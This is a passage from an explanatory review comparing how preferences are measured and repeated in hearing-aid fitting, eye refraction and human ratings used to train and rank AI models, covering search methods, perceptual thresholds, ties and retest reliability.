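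Another Iowa project simulated several methods of searching for a listener's preferred setting, using the recorded choices of 28 listeners as the answers. In *Evaluation of Hearing Aid Personalization Algorithms*, Jensen, Vyas and colleagues found that dropping the loser after every comparison did significantly worse than methods that keep a running estimate of how often each setting wins. The best of these also counted how many times it had tried each setting, and stopped when the gap between the top two was large enough to trust. After 20 comparisons, it chose one of the listener's three favourite settings about 70% of the time. Every method did poorly with 5 to 15 comparisons.

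### Walking across a grid

Hearing-aid settings have an order, but tournaments treat them as unrelated. If a listener prefers 5 dB more bass, it makes sense to try 10 dB next and skip the settings with less bass. The modified simplex procedure, which Harry Levitt and colleagues first applied to hearing aids in 1986, works this way.

The procedure arranges the settings on a grid, for instance with bass along one axis and treble along the other, in steps of 5 dB. The listener compares the current setting with one neighbour along each axis. If the listener prefers one neighbour, it becomes the current setting. If the listener prefers both, the search moves diagonally. If the listener prefers the current setting to a neighbour, the next comparison along that axis is in the opposite direction.

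Suppose a listener would be happiest with 10 dB more bass and 5 dB less treble than the prescription. The table shows an error-free search under a simplified version of Franck and colleagues' rules. The search ends when it has been at the same setting three times.

| Round | Current setting | Bass comparison | Treble comparison | Next setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bass 0, treble 0 | Prefers bass +5 | Rejects treble +5 | Bass +5, treble 0 |
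| 2 | Bass +5, treble 0 | Prefers bass +10 | Prefers treble −5 | Bass +10, treble −5 |
| 3 | Bass +10, treble −5 | Rejects bass +15 | Rejects treble −10 | No change |
| 4 | Bass +10, treble −5 | Rejects bass +5 | Rejects treble 0 | No change |

This takes eight comparisons, or 24 if the listener hears each pair three times, as in most early studies. A grid running from −15 to +15 dB in both directions has 49 settings, and comparing every setting with every other would require 1,176 pairs.

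The search can go wrong if a listener likes two very different settings, because it moves towards the nearer one and stops there. It also struggles when neighbouring settings sound the same, since the listener's guesses then decide where it goes. Franck and colleagues tried to solve the second problem by varying the step size. Their grid had three directions, one for each of three ways of processing speech, with ten positions in each, for 1,000 combinations. The search began with large steps and halved them as it went on, but lengthened them again if the listener could not hear a difference even after a replay. It stopped after 54 comparisons at most. In a test of different step sizes on five listeners with normal hearing, larger steps gave more repeatable results but were worse at homing in on the best setting.

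Houben and Dreschler (2007), in *Interactive fitting of hearing aids*, had listeners show they could hear a difference before giving a preference. The 11 listeners heard three samples, two of them identical, and had to pick the odd one out. They said whether they preferred it only if they had picked correctly. After a wrong answer, the next difference was 1.7 times as large.

The search took about five minutes for two controls, compared with more than 20 minutes in an earlier study, but it led to a change that listeners with hearing loss both noticed and preferred in only about four cases out of ten. They could tell the final setting from the starting one 65% of the time, and when they could, they preferred the final setting 60% of the time. Houben and Dreschler suspect that the odd-one-out test was partly to blame, because the samples lasted about four seconds, long enough for listeners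 to lose attention and miss a difference they could otherwise have heard. Adding a third control more than doubled the time, and the researchers doubted that clinics could use the method for more than three controls.

### Choosing the next question

A simplex search chooses the next settings based on the listener's latest answers and makes little use of earlier ones. Bayesian optimisation uses all the answers to estimate how much the listener would like every possible setting, including those they haven't heard, and then picks the pair most likely to lead to a better setting.

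The best-known version in hearing aids is SoundSense Learn, a phone app from the Danish manufacturer Widex. It adjusts bass, middle and treble, with 13 positions for each, which gives the 2,197 settings mentioned earlier. Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues (2021), in *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*, explain how it works:

1. The app plays two randomly chosen settings, A and B. The listener moves a slider to show which is better and by how much.
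2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the listener's preference for every setting, along with how uncertain each estimate is. It assumes that similar settings have similar values, so each answer also says something about the settings nearby.
3. The app calculates where it could expect the largest improvement on the best setting so far, and uses this to choose the next pair.
4. The search ends when the listener is satisfied, when little further improvement is likely, or after 24 comparisons.

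The third step favours settings whose estimates are more uncertain. Suppose the model estimates that one setting is 0.1 points better than the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that another is 0.1 points worse, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected improvement counts only the possible gains, because the listener can always keep the current best. It is 0.11 for the first setting and 0.15 for the second, so the app would try the second, even though it is probably worse than the current best.

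The slider also helps, because "much better" gives the model more information than a choice alone. Anthropic's early interface collected the same kind of detail on an eight-point scale, but the researchers then discarded it.

The method depends on similar settings having similar values. Vyas and colleagues found support for this in the Iowa data. They replayed each listener's round robin 100 times, drawing the answers at random in the proportions the listener had given. The winner sometimes changed, but the new winner was usually close to the old one. The average distance between them was 3.3, compared with 16.1 for settings picked at random.

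They used this to design their own search. It first compares five widely spaced settings with one another, for example in ten questions, and averages their positions, giving more weight to settings that won more often. It then compares the early winners with the settings closest to that average. In simulations, the search typically needed 25 comparisons to find a setting almost as good as the listener's favourite, half as many as the best existing method they tested. This spares listeners from hearing all 105 pairs. However, the simulated listeners were steadier than real ones, because their preferences never drifted and they never got tired.

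None of these methods can find a best setting for a listener who has no consistent preference. In an early test of the Widex system, eight of ten people reached a setting they preferred to the original in a blind comparison, but the search never converged for the other two.

### A blind test of the learned settings

People who have spent time tuning a hearing aid may like the result simply because it is theirs. *Perceptual Effects of Adjusting Hearing-Aid Gain by Means of a Machine-Learning Approach* (Jensen, Hau and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. Several of the researchers worked for Widex, but a separate laboratory ran the tests.

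Twenty experienced hearing-aid wearers (average age 72) tuned a pair of aids for 12 recorded scenes, using 20 comparisons per scene. The aids were on a dummy head in a room full of loudspeakers, and the participants listened through headphones in the next room. They aimed for sound quality in four music scenes, comfort in four scenes that included traffic and a canteen, and clarity in four scenes of speech in background noise.

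The researchers then recorded each scene through the dummy's ears with three settings: the basic prescription, the same prescription with the aid's automatic adjustment for different kinds of sound, and the setting the participant had tuned. On a second visit, the participants rated the recordings from 0 to 100. Neither they nor the experimenter knew which setting each recording used.

| What participants rated | Basic prescription | With automatic adjustment | Tuned by the participant |
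|---|---|---|---|
| Sound quality (music) | 32.6 | 60.0 | 66.5 |
| Comfort, all four scenes | 46.3 | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Comfort, traffic only | 41.2 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Speech clarity | 47.3 | 48.6 | 49.5 |

Tuning improved the sound quality of music, but by much less than the automatic adjustment already had. The basic prescription treated music partly as noise and turned it down, and the automatic adjustment corrected this. Tuning also made traffic noise more comfortable to hear. The other differences between the tuned and automatic settings were not statistically significant.

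The three other comfort scenes contained the babble of voices. Some participants said it was "impolite to listen in on private conversations", and Jensen and colleagues suggest that such reactions made participants' choices less consistent. The app may have been able to improve speech clarity only slightly, because the prescription is already designed to make speech understandable and the app could adjust only three broad frequency bands.

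The averages hide large differences between people. Two participants rated their own tuned settings for music well below the automatic ones. In a shorter account of the same experiment, *Effects of personalizing hearing-aid parameter settings using a real-time machine-learning approach*, Jensen, Balling and Nielsen (2019) say the most likely reason for such results is that these people changed what they were listening for during the comparisons. The app still produced a setting for them, so getting a setting doesn't prove that the search worked. A blind comparison with the original setting can reveal the problem, and it takes only a few more questions.

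The participants' adjustments covered almost the whole available range, and many reached its limits. The size and direction of an adjustment poorly predicted how much a person would benefit. On average, people added about 5 dB of bass. They might have added less if they had heard their own voices through the aids, which the dummy head made impossible.

### Three groups of listeners

If listeners fall into a few groups, the search only has to identify a person's group. Houben, Reinten and colleagues (2023), in *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners*, tried this with noise reduction, which turns down the parts of a sound that seem to be noise. Stronger settings remove more of the background but distort speech more.

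Thirty people, ten each with normal hearing, mild loss and more severe loss, compared ten strengths between 0 and 18 dB. The researchers asked them to choose the sound they would prefer if they had to listen all day. Each person heard every pair twice in each order, making 180 comparisons. The researchers then fitted a version of the logistic equation above in which value follows a curve that peaks at the person's favourite strength and falls on either side. This requires estimating far fewer numbers than giving each strength a separate value.

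Six of the 30 listeners wanted no noise reduction. The other 24 preferred either a medium strength, about 11 dB on average, or the maximum of 18 dB. People with more hearing loss tended to want more noise reduction, but all three groups included at least one of the ten listeners with the most severe loss, so an audiologist could not have chosen the right strength from the audiogram alone.

Houben and colleagues propose using about 15 comparisons to place a patient in one of three groups, based on how much noise reduction the patient prefers. They tested this by drawing small random samples from each listener's 180 answers and checking how often a sample gave the same group as the full set. For most people who wanted either no noise reduction or the maximum, 10 to 20 comparisons were nearly always enough. But for five listeners, most of them in the middle group, agreement never reached 50%,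 compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The test also somewhat overestimates accuracy, because the samples came from the same answers that had defined the groups. If a patient's result is unclear, the researchers recommend the medium strength.

Clinics rarely use such methods. Houben and colleagues cite a survey of 251 audiologists about how they set noise reduction. Of these, 58% chose the manufacturer's default and 38% relied on their own expertise, leaving 4% for everything else. The survey did not cover the rest of the fitting, but Houben and colleagues write that paired comparisons are not routine there either, and that the time they take is an understandable reason.

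## How large a difference must be before people can judge it

All these search methods assume that the listener can judge the difference between two settings, which requires hearing the difference and preferring one of the settings. Researchers call the smallest change a person can reliably detect the just-noticeable difference. The preference threshold, the smallest change a person reliably judges "better" or "worse", is usually larger because people can notice a change without caring about it. Someone may hear that a friend has turned up the treble on a radio and be happy with it either way.

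A research group in Glasgow measured both thresholds for hearing-aid gain in a series of experiments, the first using steady noise and the last using a Sherlock Holmes story.

### Hearing a change

In their first experiment, Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer tested 38 people with hearing loss, using noise with the same balance of frequencies as speech. The listeners could just detect an increase of about 2.8 dB in any single frequency band except the lowest.

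Clinicians usually test their adjustments with speech, so the next experiment, *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, used short sentences such as "she cut with her knife". The 41 listeners, with a median age of 69, heard each sentence twice and said whether the two versions, which were identical in half the trials, sounded the same or different. When the researchers raised the gain across a band about two octaves wide, the median just-noticeable difference was 3.7 dB for low frequencies, 3.8 dB for middle frequencies and 6.8 dB for high frequencies. Changes confined to one octave had to be larger to be noticed, up to 9.6 dB around 4 kHz. Listeners could detect an increase of 2.0 dB when the whole sentence became louder.

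Steady noise contains every pitch all the time, but a sentence contains high pitches only at moments, such as during an "s", so the listener gets few chances to hear a change in treble. Listeners also differed a lot. In the high band, the middle half had thresholds between 4.7 and 9.1 dB, and neither age nor hearing-aid experience predicted who would have a low threshold.

People can sometimes hear differences smaller than the just-noticeable difference. The same sound seems slightly different from one hearing to the next, and researchers divide the gap between two sounds by the size of this random variation to get a ratio called d′ (d-prime). The Glasgow researchers set the just-noticeable difference at a d′ of 1, where the gap equals one standard deviation of the variation. An unbiased listener asked whether two sounds this far apart are the same or different is right only about 55% of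 the time.

The tolerance for fitting hearing aids is 5 dB. By these figures, a typical listener would not notice an error of that size in a single octave after hearing one short sentence. The error could still matter, because a person can lose some speech understanding without hearing that anything has changed. Findings from earlier studies conflict on whether errors this small do any harm.

### Preferring a change

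The group then used the same sentences to measure preferences. Listeners compared their usual gain with an altered version and answered "better", "worse" or "no difference". *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments* (Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor, 2021) reports median preference thresholds ranging from 5 to 9 dB for boosts and from 4 to 12 dB for cuts. The average thresholds for boosts were 5.8, 6.4 and 9.3 dB in the low, middle and high bands, 2 to 3 dB above the just-noticeable differences. Listeners were also asked to describe the changes with words such as "tinny", but they disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about which word fitted which change.

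The sentences lasted only 1.6 seconds on average, and an audiologist may talk for longer than that. To find out whether longer speech would help, Whitmer and colleagues tested 29 adults who had worn hearing aids, 26 of whom had taken part in the earlier preference experiment. In each trial, participants listened through headphones to two consecutive 2-, 4- or 6-second segments of "The Naval Treaty", a Sherlock Holmes story. The first segment had the listener's usual or prescribed gain. In the second, the researchers raised or lowered the gain in one frequency band by 6 or 12 dB, or changed nothing. Each participant judged every combination ten times, for a total of 390 judgements.

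The table gives the average preference thresholds in dB, with the earlier experiment in the first row.

| Speech sample | Low boost | Low cut | Middle boost | Middle cut | High boost | High cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| 2 seconds | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| 4 seconds | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 6 seconds | 3.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 11.6 |

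Longer segments lowered the threshold for every change except cuts in treble, where it stayed close to 12 dB, the largest change in the experiment. Most of the improvement came from lengthening the segments from 2 to 4 seconds. People who had done worse on a test of attention and memory benefited more from the extra time.

Whitmer and colleagues counted a listener's judgements of an adjustment as reliable if at least seven of the ten answers were the same. Someone answering at random would do this about 6% of the time. The median listener was reliable for 67% of the adjustments with 2-second segments and 75% with 4-second segments, with no further rise at 6 seconds. This measure slightly overstates how well listeners could judge the adjustments, because someone who says "no difference" ten times also counts as reliable. Agreement between listeners also improved up to 4 seconds and then levelled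 off.

Thirty of the 390 trials were null pairs, in which the gain stayed the same. Listeners still called the second segment better or worse about 16% of the time, compared with 6% in the earlier experiment, which played the same sentence twice. Whitmer and colleagues attributed the increase to the different words in the two segments. The words also differ in a clinic, where the audiologist says something, changes the setting and then says something else.

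These false reports hardly affect the thresholds, which rose by an average of only 0.4 dB when the researchers recalculated them with the null-pair answers from the earlier experiment. False reports matter more when an audiologist asks a patient only once, because the audiologist cannot tell from a single "better" whether the patient heard the adjustment. Patients also report benefits from sham fittings, in which nothing has changed.

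The researchers write that the thresholds are well above the adjustments clinicians commonly make, especially at high pitches, although they do not say how large the usual adjustment is. Even with 6 seconds of speech, a boost has to be about 3 to 6 dB to reach the threshold, and a cut about 5 to 12 dB. They advise clinicians to make adjustments large enough to hear, and to say more than "how's that sound?" afterward. The simplex search described earlier often moves in steps of 5 dB, which is reasonable for bass but probably too small for treble, at least with short samples of speech.

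### What a forced choice does below the threshold

The Glasgow listeners could answer "no difference". In a forced choice, "I can't tell" would have become a vote for one of the settings.

Suppose a listener hears the difference between settings A and B in one trial out of five and prefers A whenever they hear it. If the listener may answer "no difference", 100 trials give 20 votes for A and 80 answers of "no difference". If the listener must choose, the 80 guesses split evenly, giving about 60 votes for A and 40 for B.

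A second listener hears the difference every time but prefers A in only 60 trials, perhaps because they sometimes listen for clarity and sometimes for comfort. The forced choices again split 60 to 40, so an audiologist who saw only those choices could not tell the two patients apart. But the first could wear either setting, while the second might want both, for different places.

*Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences* (Punch, Rakerd and Amlani, 2001) compared forced choice with a method that also allowed "no preference" as an answer. Fifteen people with normal hearing listened to speech in background noise through nine settings that differed in their balance of bass and treble. They compared every setting with every other for how well they could understand the speech, once with each method. Their favourites tended to be the same either way, but were significantly more reliable when they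 could answer "no preference". The study was small, and people with hearing loss might behave differently, but it gives no sign that allowing "no preference" leads to a worse setting.

The case for forcing a choice is that people often know more than they think. At a d′ of 1, listeners are right only about 55% of the time in the same-different test, but an unbiased listener who has to say which of two sounds has more of some quality is right 76% of the time. With half that sensitivity, the listener is still right 64% of the time, and the majority of 25 answers will be right about 92% of the time. A cautious listener allowed to say "no difference" might have said it in most of those trials, and the evidence would have been lost. People also differ in how sure they need to be before they name a winner, and forcing everyone to choose keeps that difference from affecting the results.

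This argument holds only if there are many trials and guesses fall evenly on both sides. In a clinic, the patient may judge a pair only once, and the audiologist uses that answer to choose what to try next, so a guess can send the search in the wrong direction. Patients may also guess one option more often, such as whichever sound came second, and extra trials will not cancel out that bias unless the order varies. In an eye examination, forbidding "the same" would also remove the answer that examiners normally use to decide when to stop.

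One compromise is to force the choice but also ask how sure the person is. Levitt, Neuman and Oden (1995), in *Combining ratings and paired comparisons in hearing aid evaluation*, proposed adding a confidence rating to each choice between hearing aids. The audiologist can then count a weak preference but give it less weight.

### Ties between AI answers

An audiologist can make two settings differ by exactly 6 dB. AI developers have no such unit for the difference between two answers, so they can't measure a just-noticeable difference in the same way. They can instead look at how often people call two answers a tie and how evenly the other votes split.

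Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties were more common between models of similar quality, as one might expect. The data were votes from Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 non-tie votes, and 21.1% among those pairs whose non-tie votes split 60 to 40 or closer. The second figure probably comes from very few pairs, since only six of the 34 in Lee's main analysis were that close.

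Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, which analyzed about 160,000 votes from three Arena datasets. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. The gap between two models' ratings barely predicted whether a vote would be a draw, though draws were slightly less common in the most mismatched tenth of comparisons. The question mattered more. An AI model graded 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and objectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. For example, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly when asked for the capital of France.

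The two studies used different data and possibly different definitions of a tie, since some sites let voters say that both answers are bad and others don't. Tang and colleagues' evidence is broader, and it suggests that a tie depends more on the two answers than on the models that wrote them. They also tested this by leaving draws out when updating the models' ratings. The ratings then predicted later votes better, by a relative 0.5% to 3% depending on the rating system, even though those votes included draws.

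Leaderboards rely on the idea that weak preferences add up, and Lee shows how quickly the cost grows. If a share *p* of the votes that pick a winner go to one model, the number of votes needed is roughly:

n = 2.63 / (p − 0.5)²

For a 90% chance of detecting a 60–40 split at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 260 votes. A 55–45 split needs about 1,050, because halving the margin roughly quadruples the number required. Close contests are common. In a dataset of votes on computer code, where people could run the programs before choosing, 41% of the pairs of models were within 60–40. Lee therefore warns that a comparison without a clear winner often means the researchers collected too few votes, and doesn't show that the models are equally good.

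The formula also explains how a developer can detect an improvement that hardly any user would notice. A thousand votes can establish that 55% of choices favour the new model, but the same split would appear if nine people out of ten were guessing and the tenth always preferred it. This may not matter when deciding which model is better on average, but it does matter when deciding whether anyone will be happier with the new one.

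### What training does with a tie

The Bradley-Terry equation allows only two outcomes, a win for one option or the other, so a developer who uses it to train a reward model cannot label a pair as a tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026 edition) lists this first among the equation's limitations.

Most developers drop ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compared 3,600 pairs of legal answers and kept only the 1,220 with a winner. Fixed rules determined the winners, so no annotator was guessing, but two-thirds of the comparisons still went unused in training.

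Dropping ties makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 48 prefer A, 32 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 60% of the votes, although fewer than half of the people preferred it. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses this kind of bias and replaces the standard equation with one that allows ties. In a common version, an answer has to be ahead by a margin *m* before it is likely to win:

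P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vA − vB − m)))

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With a margin of 1, two equally good answers each win 27% of the time and tie 46% of the time. If A is worth 1 more than B, A wins 50% of the time, B wins 12% of the time, and they tie 38% of the time. The margin works much like the preference threshold in the Glasgow experiments. The researchers reported benefits from including ties but left tests on human-labelled ties to future work.

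If annotators can't mark a tie, their guesses on pairs they can't decide between go into the training data as preferences. Averaging helps less than it does on a leaderboard, because a pair may have only one annotator, as in Anthropic's early dataset. The guesses can then cancel out only across different pairs. If undecided annotators tend to pick the longer answer, the guesses won't cancel out, and the reward model will learn to favour length.

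Some recent evaluations allow for indecision. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "tie" when both answers were equally good, or a separate label when both were bad or they couldn't judge, which is more informative than a single "no difference" button. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human annotators could also choose a tie, and the researchers recorded a tie for an AI judge when its two comparisons of the same pair disagreed.

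Other developers choose paired comparisons because they produce fewer ties. *TaP* (2025) used AI models to judge answers in pairs because models that scored answers one at a time often gave similar answers the same score. Comparing two answers side by side may reveal a real difference that the scores were too coarse to show, or it may just force the judge to guess. A null pair or a repeated question would help to tell which.

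### Asking how much better

Many AI interfaces ask annotators how strongly they prefer an answer, much as Levitt and colleagues proposed for hearing aids. These ratings carry some information about how reliable a choice is. In a small test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people were less likely to repeat a choice they had called "slightly better" than one they had called "much better".

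Ratings of preference strength seem to carry less information than a developer might hope. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that in HelpSteer3, a public dataset, another annotator whose answer had been set aside was only 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with a strong preference than with a weaker one. In *ResponseRank* (2025), training a reward model on whether each preference was "slight" or "clear" raised its score on a standard test by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this partly to noise in the ratings and partly to a shortage of pairs with different strengths to compare. One annotator's "slight" may also be another's "clear", so a rating is probably most useful for comparing preferences from the same person.

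### Differences that annotators never read

Annotators can stop reading an answer partway through, whereas listeners can hardly avoid hearing all of both sound samples. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what annotators read by blurring the text on the screen, so that they had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 participants judged 1,000 pairs of answers, with three people judging each pair.

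They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer, but skipped more and more towards the end. They also skipped more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose, about 22 on average compared with 16. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people often recognise the worse answer early and see no need to finish it. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues' *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study of 24 people, also found that people read preferred and rejected answers differently.

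Skipping text may be harmless when one answer is plainly worse. Annotators who disagreed about a pair had read 57% of the words, compared with 58% for those who agreed. Nobody reaches 100%, because readers pass over words such as "the" too quickly for them to register. But agreement is a weak test of whether skipping is harmless, since two people who both stop halfway can agree while missing a mistake in the last paragraph.

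People did not reread more often when the two answers were more similar, although a second look would seem most useful for those pairs. When people went back and forth between the answers, they were more likely to disagree with other annotators, perhaps because those pairs were harder to judge.

The answers in this experiment averaged about 136 words, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the texts. Annotators may well skip more in answers several pages long. The blurred screen also made reading slower and less natural. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of an answer, which would at least show whether an annotator had seen the difference they were supposed to judge.

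## Whether the same person gives the same answer again

People who can't perceive a difference between two options, or haven't read far enough to find it, will often choose differently the next time. The simplest way to check an answer is to ask again. Optometrists have the best data on repeated answers, although they usually repeat the whole examination instead of a single question, often with a different examiner.

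### One patient, many optometrists

Suppose many optometrists refract the same eye. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely their results spread around the average, and researchers use it to calculate two figures:

- The 95% limits of agreement are the mean ± 1.96 × SD. About 95% of the optometrists' results should fall between them.
- The 95% reproducibility limit is 1.96 × √2 × SD. Two optometrists chosen at random should differ by less than this 95% of the time.

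The √2 allows for errors in both results. The difference between two independent results has twice the variance of one result, so its SD is √2 times as large.

*Interexaminer reproducibility for subjective refractions for an ametropic participant* (Mathebula and Rubin, 2022) describes an earlier study by MacKenzie in which 40 optometrists refracted the same 29-year-old. Their spherical equivalents averaged about −0.83 D, with an SD of 0.28 D. The limits of agreement were therefore −1.38 and −0.28 D, and the reproducibility limit was 0.78 D, or about three lens steps. Most pairs of optometrists would differ by much less than that, and half would differ by no more than about 0.27 D if the results are normally distributed.

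The limits of agreement quoted earlier for refraction software were calculated from differences between two methods, so they already include the errors of both and don't need to be multiplied by √2. Bullimore and colleagues calculated limits in the same way after two examiners had refracted 86 people. The limits were −0.90 and +0.65 D, or 0.78 D either side of the average difference, which matches MacKenzie's figure.

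Examiners in most studies before MacKenzie's knew that researchers would compare their results, which may have led them to take more care. Shah, Edgar and colleagues (2009), in *Standardised Patient Methodology to Assess Refractive Error Reproducibility*, sent three trained patients to about 100 optometrists in and around London. The optometrists had agreed to take part but didn't know when the patients would come or who they were. Two of the patients were professional actors, and the third was one of the researchers, an optometrist with acting experience who avoided technical words so as not to give herself away. All three had practised giving accurate and consistent answers.

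| Patient | Average spherical equivalent (right, left) | Reproducibility limit (right, left) | Optometrists who advised new glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 20 with headaches | −4.06 D, −4.01 D | 0.55 D, 0.55 D | 53% |
| Woman of 44 with trouble seeing close up | +2.05 D, +3.65 D | 0.69 D, 0.75 D | 69% |
| Man of 59 who had seen flashing lights | +0.09 D, +0.01 D | 0.44 D, 0.42 D | 39% |

On average, 81% of the results were within 0.25 D of a benchmark set by experienced clinicians, and 97% were within 0.50 D. Agreement was worse for reading prescriptions, which add plus power to the distance lens, with limits of up to 1.08 D. Ordinary patients may answer less consistently than trained ones, so the limits for them could be wider. The study also provides little evidence about astigmatism, because all three patients had very little of it.

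The optometrists agreed much less about what to advise. At the rates in the table, two optometrists chosen at random would give the 20-year-old the same advice about new glasses only half the time (0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50), as often as two coin tosses would match. Their measurements of her eyes were fairly close, but the advice is either yes or no, so a small difference in measurement can change it in a borderline case.

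For their own study, Mathebula and Rubin chose a more difficult patient, a short-sighted woman between 25 and 30 who had lost her glasses. Fifty optometrists in and around Polokwane, South Africa, refracted her without knowing about the study. Her average prescription was −7.68 −4.50 × 10 in the right eye and −4.59 −1.85 × 178 in the left. The reproducibility limit was 1.71 D for the right eye and, according to the paper, 0.75 D for the left. The left-eye figure may be too low, because the variance printed for that eye gives a limit of about 1.1 D.

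Removing the outliers brought the reported limits below 1 D for both eyes. These limits fairly describe how closely most optometrists agree, but they don't help a patient who visits one of the outliers, because she has only one result and can't tell that it is unusual.

*Variation in Manifest Subjective Refraction in a Population Screened for Refractive Surgery* (Langenbucher, Wendelstein and colleagues, 2026) covered far more patients. Three optometrists refracted each of 175 short-sighted eyes on three different days, in the same room and with the same equipment. The SD for the spherical equivalent was 0.17 D, which gives a reproducibility limit of 0.47 D. Both figures are probably a little low, because the formula appears to divide the sum of squared deviations by three. The usual divisor is two, since the mean comes from the same three readings, and using it raises the SD to about 0.21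 D and the limit to 0.58 D.

The spherical equivalent didn't vary more in more short-sighted eyes, so a strong sphere alone probably doesn't explain the 1.71 D in Polokwane. Stronger cylinders did vary more, and the Polokwane patient's right eye had one of 4.50 D. That eye also read less well than the left through a pinhole, which removes most blur, so the patient may never have seen the letters really sharply with it.

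Results also vary when the examiner stays the same. Ohlendorf, Leube and Wahl (2016), in *Steps towards Smarter Solutions in Optometry and Ophthalmology*, cite one study in which an examiner's repeated refractions had limits of ±0.29 D and another in which the limits were ±0.63 D or wider. In their own experiment, two optometrists each used three kinds of equipment to refract separate groups of 36 and 38 people. The limits between kinds of equipment ranged from ±0.45 to ±0.65 D, not much narrower than the limits between different optometrists. So the patient's answers and the procedure itself probably cause a good part of the variation.

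Ohlendorf and colleagues also cite 0.50 D as the smallest change that matters clinically. Two optometrists can easily differ by that much on the same eye, so a patient who changes optometrist and gets a prescription 0.50 D stronger can't be sure their eye has changed.

### Setting a hearing aid twice

Hearing-aid researchers usually have a listener repeat a whole search and then compare the two final settings. Kuk and Pape did this in 1992 with the simplex procedure, the step-by-step search across a grid, and most listeners arrived at the same or a similar setting when they repeated it. Nelson, Perry and colleagues review this and other studies in *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility*. The correlation between first and second settings ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, and the standard deviation of one person's repeated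 settings was typically 5 dB or less.

By the formula used for lenses, that SD of 5 dB gives a limit of almost 14 dB. The same person doing the same task could therefore choose two settings that differ about 24-fold in sound power.

Nelson and colleagues had 30 people aged 59 to 78 with mild to moderate hearing loss adjust a simulated hearing aid. The listeners sat among 48 loudspeakers playing recorded restaurant noise and tried to make a woman's voice as clear as possible. They used two on-screen wheels, one for loudness and one for the balance of bass and treble. Each listener made the adjustment twice in each of 17 conditions, always starting from their own prescription.

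*Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition* (Yun, Shen and Zhang, 2022) reports that the two settings differed by an average of 5.6 dB at low pitches and 6.9 dB at high ones. Nelson and colleagues still describe their listeners as consistent, because the differences between people were large. A difference of about 6 dB is also within the range of the preference thresholds measured in Glasgow, so many listeners might not have preferred either of their two settings, in which case the inconsistency would do them little harm.

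Yun and colleagues measured repeatability with a more detailed adjustment. Twenty young adults with normal hearing turned a knob to adjust speech in six frequency bands. Each search started from random levels and took 50 adjustments, and the researchers averaged the last 40 to get the final setting. When ten of the listeners repeated the search at least a week later, their new settings typically differed from their earlier ones by more than 10 dB per band, even though averaging should have removed many momentary slips.

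The other ten listeners repeated the search in the same session, and their settings differed slightly less. When the researchers averaged neighbouring bands to imitate Nelson and colleagues' two-way split between low and high pitches, the differences fell to 5.4 and 5.9 dB, close to the earlier results. This suggests people were more consistent about the broad balance of bass and treble than about individual frequency bands. Someone might add treble at 2 kHz one time and at 4 kHz the next, and hardly notice the difference.

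Yun and colleagues point out that current clinical practice is probably more repeatable. When an audiologist fits the prescribed gain and measures it in the ear canal, the results typically vary by 2 to 7 dB. A prescription formula always gives the same target for the same audiogram, whether or not the patient likes the sound.

Reliability also depends on what the listener is asked to judge. In a 1986 study by Byrne, cited by Nelson and colleagues, people with hearing loss judged how well they could understand speech more reliably in quiet than in noise, but judged pleasantness more reliably in noise. Retest reliability on one question may therefore be a poor guide to reliability on another, even with the same listener and hearing aid.

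### Why lenses repeat better

Dioptres and decibels can't be compared directly, but variation within a person can be compared with the differences between people on each scale. The right eyes of Shah and colleagues' patients differed by up to 6 D, about eight times the largest reproducibility limit for distance vision. These patients weren't a random sample, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. For hearing aids, a correlation of 0.7 between a first and a second setting means that about 30% of the variance comes from the same person choosing different settings.

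The most convincing explanation is that most eyes have one best focus. Moving the lens away from it in either direction blurs the letters, so the patient's answers bring the search back to it. *Repeatability of subjective refraction in myopic and keratoconic subjects* (2001) is a good test of this explanation because it includes people with keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea bulges into an irregular cone. No spectacle lens can give such an eye a really sharp image. The median difference between two refractions was four to six times larger in these patients than in people with ordinary short sight.

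Refracting over a rigid contact lens, which gives the eye a smooth front surface, reduced the difference to about twice the normal size. Keratoconus can also make results differ by getting worse between visits, but a contact lens wouldn't prevent that, so most of the improvement probably came from the better optics.

Hearing aids often have no single best setting. Nelson and colleagues note that people can recognise speech about equally well at many settings. They also cite several studies in which listeners chose more consistently in noise than in quiet. One possible reason is that speech in a quiet room is clear at many settings, while fewer settings work in noise, where too little treble hides the consonants and too much makes the noise unpleasant.

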